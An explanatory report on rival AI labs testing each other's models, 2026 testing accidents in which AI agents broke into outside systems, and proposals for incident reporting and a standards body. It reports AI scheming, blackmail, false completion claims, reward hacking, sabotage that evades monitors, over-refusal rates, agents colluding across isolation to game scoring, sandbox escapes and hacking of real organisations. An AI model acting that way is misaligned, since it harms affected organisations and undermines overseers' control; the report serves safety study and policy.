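In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. A company chooses which of its flaws to disclose when it sends a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, but not when a rival tests its models.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale, and the testers used the public API, through which outside software sends prompts to a model. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

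The results cover models that are now outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the reports came out, and both companies have replaced their leading models several times since.

### What the two companies found

OpenAI first tested how models handle conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, called a system message, which the model should follow even when a user argues. In the simplest test, the system message contained a password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations, where the user repeatedly pushed the model to break a rule, the two Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the other models tested.

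Both Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and reworked each one in about 20 ways, such as translating it or adding a string of distracting rules. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a successful attack. The Claude models did have one real weakness, in that they sometimes answered a harmful question when the user framed it as a question about the past.

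The companies' models differed most in how often they invented answers. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of them. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often, so they gave more correct answers but also more false ones. In one of the two tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Whether it is better to refuse more often depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

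OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model takes an action it shouldn't or lies about it afterwards. It ran 13 artificial scenarios 100 times each. In one, a model got an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. Every model's average scheming rate was below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

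Anthropic's testers automated most of their work. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of long conversations, starting from 250 prepared ideas. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

When the system message encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. The simulated user usually only had to ask. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. A second automated tester, which had no prepared ideas, investigated each model 50 times and found o3 no better than the Claude models. o3's advantage therefore depended partly on the testing method.

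Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, a simulated user described apparent delusions, and the model first suggested getting help but began encouraging the user after a few more messages. This happened most with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models rarely refused harmless requests. o3 clearly did so in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

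Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone. o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues had to modify the scenarios for these two models and advise treating the results as proof that the behaviour can occur, not as a way to rank models.

Anthropic's testers judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. That judgment is more believable from a competitor than it would be from OpenAI.

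### What a rival adds and where its tests mislead

A rival's tests are useful mainly because a different team thought of them. Nobody can try every situation in which a model might misbehave, and a company's own testers tend to return to the problems they already know about. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" as covering areas outside its own priorities.

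A competitor also has a motive to find faults, but in 2025 that motive was probably weaker than it sounds, because both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models. They exchanged results beforehand to avoid serious misunderstandings. This arrangement can keep both sides fair or lead them to hold back criticism, and readers can't easily tell which happened.

Tests designed around one company's models can also mislead when the company applies them to another's. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for ones that its smaller reasoning models failed. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Suppose there are 100 possible scenarios and models A and B each fail 20 of them, so they are equally safe. A's developer builds a test from 15 of the scenarios that A fails. If B's weaknesses are unrelated to A's, B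 will fail about 20% of those 15, or 3, and will look five times safer than A. If the developer then trains A to pass all 15, B will look worse than A, though B hasn't changed. A new test that neither company had seen would give a fairer comparison.

Testers can also misjudge a rival's model by running it in software built for a different one. Bowman and colleagues ran OpenAI's models mostly in a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations. In another test, which measured whether a model could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. The testers thought most of that difference came from the set-up, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps. An unsuitable set-up can therefore make a rival's model look safer than it is, which is more dangerous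 than making it look less safe.

The exercise also came too late to affect a release. The testers were somewhat reassured that people had been using the models for some time without major surprises.

Neither company traced a particular change in its models to the other's tests, though both could point to improvements in newer models. Anthropic said OpenAI's results had revealed limitations in Claude. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings mostly matched what OpenAI was already working on. Both were clearer about what they had learned as testers. Anthropic saw many ways to improve its evaluations, and OpenAI re-examined some of its own.

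Bowman and colleagues predicted that evaluating other developers' models would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more people with less effort. However, a developer can also train its model on a published test.

### The agreement of 2026

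A year later, the two companies reportedly came close to a more formal arrangement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published by The Information on 21 September 2026, relied on one unnamed person. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which relayed the report in *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year, and neither company would comment.

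Under the proposed agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic would each get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer.

News outlets then interpreted this uncertainty in opposite ways. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, said the details might change as negotiations continued. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quoted a podcast summary saying the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The podcast was summarising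 someone else's report, so it is weak evidence of a collapse. The original headline best fits talks that came close to a deal and then stopped, at least for a while. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement or a second exercise since then.

Nobody has established why the deal stalled. Ehsan suggests that the companies feared a tester could use its access for distillation, which looks much like testing from the outside because both involve sending thousands of prompts and recording the replies. The promise not to keep data would have addressed this fear, but it could also have made the testing worse. OpenAI's staff had discovered the grader's mistakes in 2025 only by going back and reading the answers.

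Ehsan also argues that revealing a model's failures has an immediate commercial cost, while the safety benefit is spread thinly. That argument is less convincing here, because the two companies had already published each other's faults in 2025 and continued doing business. OpenAI's managers and lawyers may simply have had more urgent work because of the company's incidents.

The agreement might have been useful even though it covered only public models. The 2025 exercise depended on both companies wanting to take part that summer. A binding contract could have committed them to repeat it, including in a year when one of them expected to look bad.

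### Musk's proposal to test before release

Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, proposed that leading developers hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this first version of the proposal, from an interview published on 23 July 2026, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The government would step in only if one company reported a problem with another's model and the other company did nothing about it. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready.

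Musk went further at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, proposing that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies all run their own tests on one another's models, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) reports that he thought this would work without a regulator because a rival that found an unresolved flaw could warn the public, and a company that released the model anyway would risk lawsuits or criminal charges.

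Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". But Musk acknowledged in September that his competitors had not accepted the plan.

The proposal fixes the worst limitation of the 2025 exercise, since a developer warned before release can still change the release. Whether two weeks is long enough depends on the test. Anthropic's second automated tester took about half an hour per investigation, so 50 investigations of a model would take 25 hours even if run one after another. Checking the results by hand takes much longer, and in 2025 about seven weeks passed between the end of testing and publication.

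Rivals' warnings would also be hard to trust. A public alarm a week before a competitor's launch could greatly benefit the company that raises it, whether or not the flaw is serious. The plan would need to require testers to hand over the prompts that produced the failure, so that the developer and a neutral party can repeat them. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, avoided part of this problem by running inspections itself, with evaluators brought in from other utilities. AI companies could do something similar through the standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September.

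Legal liability may deter companies from joining as well as from ignoring warnings. Ehsan points out that a company that lets rivals test its models acquires a written record of known risks, which a company that stays out avoids. The first to join is therefore the most exposed, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Requiring every developer to take part would remove the advantage of staying out, but the scheme would no longer be voluntary.

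Including Chinese companies makes agreement even less likely. Anthropic had already accused three of them of copying Claude, and Musk's plan would give such companies official access to new models before anyone else.

### Testers who don't sell a competing model

In December 2024, before developers tested each other's models, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (the American one is now CAISI) had a limited period to test OpenAI's unreleased o1 model. NIST reported that the institutes ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI the findings before the model came out. The institutes therefore had a chance to affect the release, which the developers who tested rivals' models in 2025 did not have.

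Government access is also voluntary and may not last. In October 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #190* listed "UK AISI regains access" among the week's policy news, which implies that the British institute had earlier lost some kind of access.

Private testers differ in how much they depend on the developers. Gray Swan, a start-up that tracks the risks of many companies' models, says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*). One assessment measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the test instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Musk's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

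The companies that tested each other in 2025 were thus among the best performers on this measure, and the two worst had not taken part. Mutual testing that requires each developer's consent can easily miss the models that need it most. An outsider with ordinary access can test those models without asking, though it sees much less than an invited tester. Gray Swan also has industry ties, since it developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips.

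| Tester | What it can examine | Who pays | How results become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival, in the 2025 exercise | Released models, with some filters relaxed | Each company pays for its own testing | Each publishes, after exchanging results |
| Government institutes, testing o1 in 2024 | An unreleased model, for a limited time | Taxpayers | The institutes publish, after informing the developer |
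| Gray Swan | Models from many developers | Gray Swan, by its own account | Gray Swan decides |
| OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026 | Unreleased models, training data, code and staff | Press coverage leaves this open | Assessors publish, within limits they negotiate with OpenAI |

### Embedded evaluators

The last entry in the table followed from a promise by Anthropic. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down, and committed the company to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could observe how a company trains a model and how it reacts to bad news, which a rival developer could not expect to see.

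By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, to see whether they could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will also see training data and records of past interventions.
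- METR, a non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face breach, will run two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. One concerns the model's alignment and the other OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it discovers.

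The assessors can get source code, saved versions of unfinished models, and conversations with the engineers responsible. This is far more than Anthropic's testers had in 2025, when they could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning. But OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs, so the arrangement is closer to a series of deep inspections than to an employee's standing access. OpenAI called this a first phase and said further "embedded engagements" would follow. thezvi was also cautious, writing in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluator.

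OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House accord it had signed in September, which includes a promise of independent assessment. The accord, the public anger over the Hugging Face breach and the pledge to match Anthropic all encouraged such agreements, so it is hard to say how much the voluntary pledge achieved by itself.

Anthropic made the promise first, but its progress is harder to establish. According to thezvi, Amodei wrote a second essay that autumn describing steps the company had taken on its own, but this does not show that evaluators were already working inside the company with employee-level access.

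Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 13 October 2026). The worry is reasonable, since someone who reads a developer's source code could accidentally reveal a great deal. A narrow rule could let the developer remove technical details but not conclusions, and require the evaluator to mark every removal. If the developer can also block unfavourable conclusions, readers learn little from a favourable one, because they don't know how many reports the developer blocked.

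Some critical findings do become public. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents by trying to defeat it, and thezvi, in *AI #192*, described the state of that monitoring as "more work left to do".

Developers rely on a few testers. In September, the podcast ChinaTalk referred to METR's "monopoly on trust". METR's reputation gives it some power to insist on publishing, because a developer that dropped it would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement. Less well-known evaluators lack this protection, and they may need the developer's permission to test its next model.

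## Testing accidents at several developers in 2026 and what was shared about them

In spring and summer 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills. All four developers had signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement in 2025. The accidents are therefore a good test of whether members warn one another when something goes wrong.

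| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or a government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; EU authorities, date unclear | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | 23 September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
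| Meta and one company | Unclear | Probably late July | Unclear | Early August |
| Google and three companies | May | End of July | Date unclear | 18 September |

Hugging Face, a site where developers exchange models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how slowly OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement, apparently as a worried user, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in an investigation of its own network. Hugging Face had already cancelled them,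 and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Anthropic started searching its own records two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its testing accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. In the most serious one, a model copied credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

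Google took longer to tell the public. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had found out. Google saw no need to announce them because its model had stopped without doing damage. But it made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson told reporters that it had notified authorities (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

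Least is known about the Medicare case. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed it himself, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records.

### One contractor behind several accidents

Irregular, an Israeli security-testing firm, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. On 4 August, OpenAI reported that a separate Irregular test of its models had also gone wrong (ComplexDiscovery). The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI says that attack happened during its own internal testing.

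Irregular's simulated networks were connected to the internet, though its customers thought that connection was closed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one test used a made-up company whose name matched a real web address. Models from several customers then attacked the real site. If anyone had noticed the first attack, a short warning to Irregular's other customers could have prevented the rest.

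Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about three months, but the company disclosed it publicly within a week of finding it. The forum can speed up disclosure only after a member knows about an incident, which limits what any sharing channel could have achieved in this case.

A warning can still help other companies notice similar incidents, because it tells them what to look for. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so someone reading runs at random would need to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. After OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to search for unexpected internet access, Anthropic found all three incidents by the second day of its review.

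### What an earlier warning could have prevented

OpenAI could have warned the other members earlier. On 4 July its agents caused a service outage, which revealed that they had gained administrative control of an internal system, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*. OpenAI took away their access, patched the system and resumed its evaluations on 7 July (CyberScoop). If it had told the other members on 5 July to check whether their own test agents were getting out, Anthropic could have found its incidents on 8 July, 16 days sooner than it did. This assumes that Anthropic would have needed three days to find them, as it did after the public announcement.

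The warning would have come too late for most of the known victims, whose break-ins happened in April, May and June, though they could have changed their passwords sooner. It probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face either, which is not a member and would not have received it. OpenAI could have prevented that attack by keeping its tests switched off for longer. Another member might have persuaded it to do so, but only if that member had already seen something similar.

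No public evidence shows that any member used the forum to warn another about these incidents. The forum keeps its exchanges confidential, so such warnings may exist, but the public record suggests that the information spread in other ways. Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted its review. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI, which is weak evidence that they weren't getting them in private.

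The forum's rules may have been part of the problem. An agent that escapes from a test arguably shows one of the dangerous capabilities covered by the forum's agreement, but a contractor's badly configured network fits none of the agreement's three categories well. Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A company lawyer reading the agreement strictly could have concluded that it didn't cover those incidents.

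Irregular ended up as the broker between its customers, which was awkward because it depended on their business. It wrote that it had timed its August account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's case stayed secret until September. Critics quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* complained that the account gave no dates or total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that an outside reader could not falsify anything in it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester that doesn't have to worry about losing customers, also had accidents in its own tests that summer. It published the number of incidents, the models involved and when it detected them.

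Irregular itself asked for clearer ways to share information between organisations, including a framework for exchanging transcripts that companies would agree on before an incident. That framework would need to include contractors. In October, AI agents in a test involving another contractor, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data (Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*).

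### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack that seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

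The researchers had unusually good access to the agents' records. They read more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader one.

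OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of its work, but could remove any other information that wasn't already public. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations, citing intellectual property. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions.

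The scope was a bigger limitation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists what the agreement excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated it
- whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work

The researchers also left out the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. So they established a lot about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have acted differently after the outage of 4 July or told anyone sooner. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own technical report for those questions, and the outside researchers did not see that report before publication. OpenAI admitted in the report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs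 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Another weakness was that the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents, because three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers did not catch the model lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing.

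METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh that risk. METR has since described what a fuller inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It thinks this could take weeks or months (The Decoder).

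### GovAI's case for compulsory investigations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, responded on 18 September with *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, in which Zaheed Kara argues that the voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. Existing law did not make up for those limits. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

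Kara wants reporting duties to cover near misses as well as accidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. On 18 July, for example, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went into spam, and Anthropic publicly disclosed the incident on 9 October (Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026)).

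For serious cases, including serious near misses, Kara would require independent investigations. Developers would have to keep specified records, plan how to fix the problems and show that they had fixed them, and someone would make sure the lessons reached the rest of the industry. He also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. These could have helped Hugging Face in July, as well as the evaluator Transluce, which found attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June but couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI.

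The practical problem is the number of incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reportedly examining tens of thousands by late September, many of them unpublished (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one deliberately difficult test, and at that rate 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts. Requiring developers to report every attempt would bury the important cases, as the forum had warned in May. Regulators could avoid this by asking for individual reports only when an agent reaches a real outside system, and for totals otherwise.

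A reporting duty also does little about accidents that the company hasn't noticed, and it may give a company a reason not to look. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a similar complaint about New York's new AI law, which they think encourages some companies to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. Kara's proposal on records would also help, because an investigator could later discover what the company had failed to read.

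In September, OpenAI introduced its own voluntary framework for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and published six more cases. It still decides which cases to make public. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the move a step in the right direction but noted that the process was still internal.

### Singapore's pilot

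Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a smaller first step on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Interested countries and other parties would run a pilot for reporting AI incidents. They would first agree on common categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and only then consider a wider system. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he modelled the idea on international aviation, which studies near misses as well as accidents and uses the lessons to raise safety standards.

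Wong also pointed out that information about the safety of frontier models currently comes from their developers, though the businesses and governments that use the models see failures too. His pilot could collect reports from these users, which the forum would never receive because only developers are members. It might also have included Google's case, since he wanted it to cover failures that cause no harm and that nobody is currently required to report. But the pilot was only a suggestion, and Wong did not say who would take part or who would receive the reports.

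Aviation is a hard model for the AI industry to copy, because a crashed aircraft is difficult to hide and investigators can usually establish whose it was. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but it had to wait for OpenAI to recognise the agent as its own.

### Why companies want confidentiality

Many people who work on incident reporting think confidential sharing will fail unless the law protects companies from the consequences of what they share. The events of 2026 give this argument some support. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development. Google said nothing in public and avoided such attention for seven weeks.

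Suppose that disclosing an accident does a company 10 units of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble, and that staying silent does none unless a journalist finds out, in which case it does 20. Silence then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. If a confidential system reduces the harm from reporting to 4, silence has the lower expected harm only when the chance of exposure is below one in five.

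A safe harbour is a legal rule that makes reporting less risky for a company by protecting it from liability for what it reports. Kara recommends testing one. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes the same case and suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they get back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. The deposit would give members something to lose by staying silent, which the forum's public rules do not.

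More than 120 technology organisations in an alliance started by Nvidia proposed another confidential channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would report incidents and near misses, reviewers would look for lessons instead of assigning blame, and no single company could control the findings.

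The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses, which have no victim to complain. It is weaker for actual break-ins, because in 2026 publicity led to checks that private channels apparently had not. Hugging Face published its notice four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, and OpenAI's public notice prompted Anthropic to check its records.

Companies should also not keep a break-in secret from the people whose systems a model has entered. SAFE's draft principles include telling affected organisations promptly. A safe harbour could protect a company's report while leaving victims free to sue over the break-in itself.

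## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, July to December 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable AI models, at first with the developers' consent and later as a legal condition of release. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar body without the government. Their plan kept the voluntary first stage of his proposal but included no one who could impose the compulsory second stage.

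### From an essay to a working group

Developers had a recent reason to want fixed rules. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes both episodes and reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials. He wanted the new body running by the end of the year.

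On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers share each frontier model with a standards body up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would test what the model could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and look for signs that it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. They would update the tests about once a quarter, at first in consultation with developers. Eventually they would write their own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

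Hassabis's competitors were mostly polite about the proposal. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger and, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block model releases from its first day.

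The White House considered the idea too. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates financial markets. Officials reportedly drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

Accounts of the reason differ. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be right, since Huang informally advises Trump and may have helped turn officials against the draft. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among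 themselves before the government got further involved.

### What OpenAI confirmed

On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). A spokesperson also told CNBC that OpenAI was discussing a shared safety framework with the other two companies (Prothom Alo, *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, 2026). Altman told a conference the same day that he wanted developers to coordinate and make sure they had enough time to proceed safely (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026).

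Almost all the more specific details come from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet, The Information. It had already reported that the talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September. On 24 September it published a fuller account, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). People familiar with the plan told the outlet that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), was tentative.

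Other outlets soon repeated the details in several languages, but they were relaying the same report, so their coverage adds little confidence. Stan wrote that her outlet had not verified the report. The design below is therefore a working group's plan as insiders reportedly described it in September, and the companies may have changed it since.

### Four jobs

The authority would first support tests by outsiders before a model's release. "Support" could mean paying the testers, arranging their access or writing the procedures they follow. Writing procedures would be useful even if the authority did nothing else. An agreed procedure could specify how long testers get, whether they see a version without safeguards, and the software set-up, which distorted some results when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025.

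The authority would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. If developers had to report within, say, three days that a model had broken into an outside system, Google would have had to report its model's break-ins instead of keeping quiet about them. It is unclear from the published accounts who would receive the reports or whether the public would see them.

The third job is to turn promises that developers have already made into standards with requirements that an auditor can mark as met or not met. In 2023, for example, developers promised the White House that they would let outsiders attack their models, but a company could keep that promise by giving one consultant access for an afternoon. A standard might require the company to give two independent teams 15 working days each with the final model, and require the teams' main findings to be published within a month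 of release.

The authority would run a system for qualifying auditors. CNA reports that the White House accord gives developers until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. The authority is unlikely to have qualified anyone by then. The record of Responsible Care suggests that what auditors examine matters at least as much as who they are.

If the developers funding the authority could influence its list of approved auditors, an auditor that embarrassed one developer might lose every developer's business at once.

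### Running tests alongside CAISI

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing. According to 李, some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to its existing ones.

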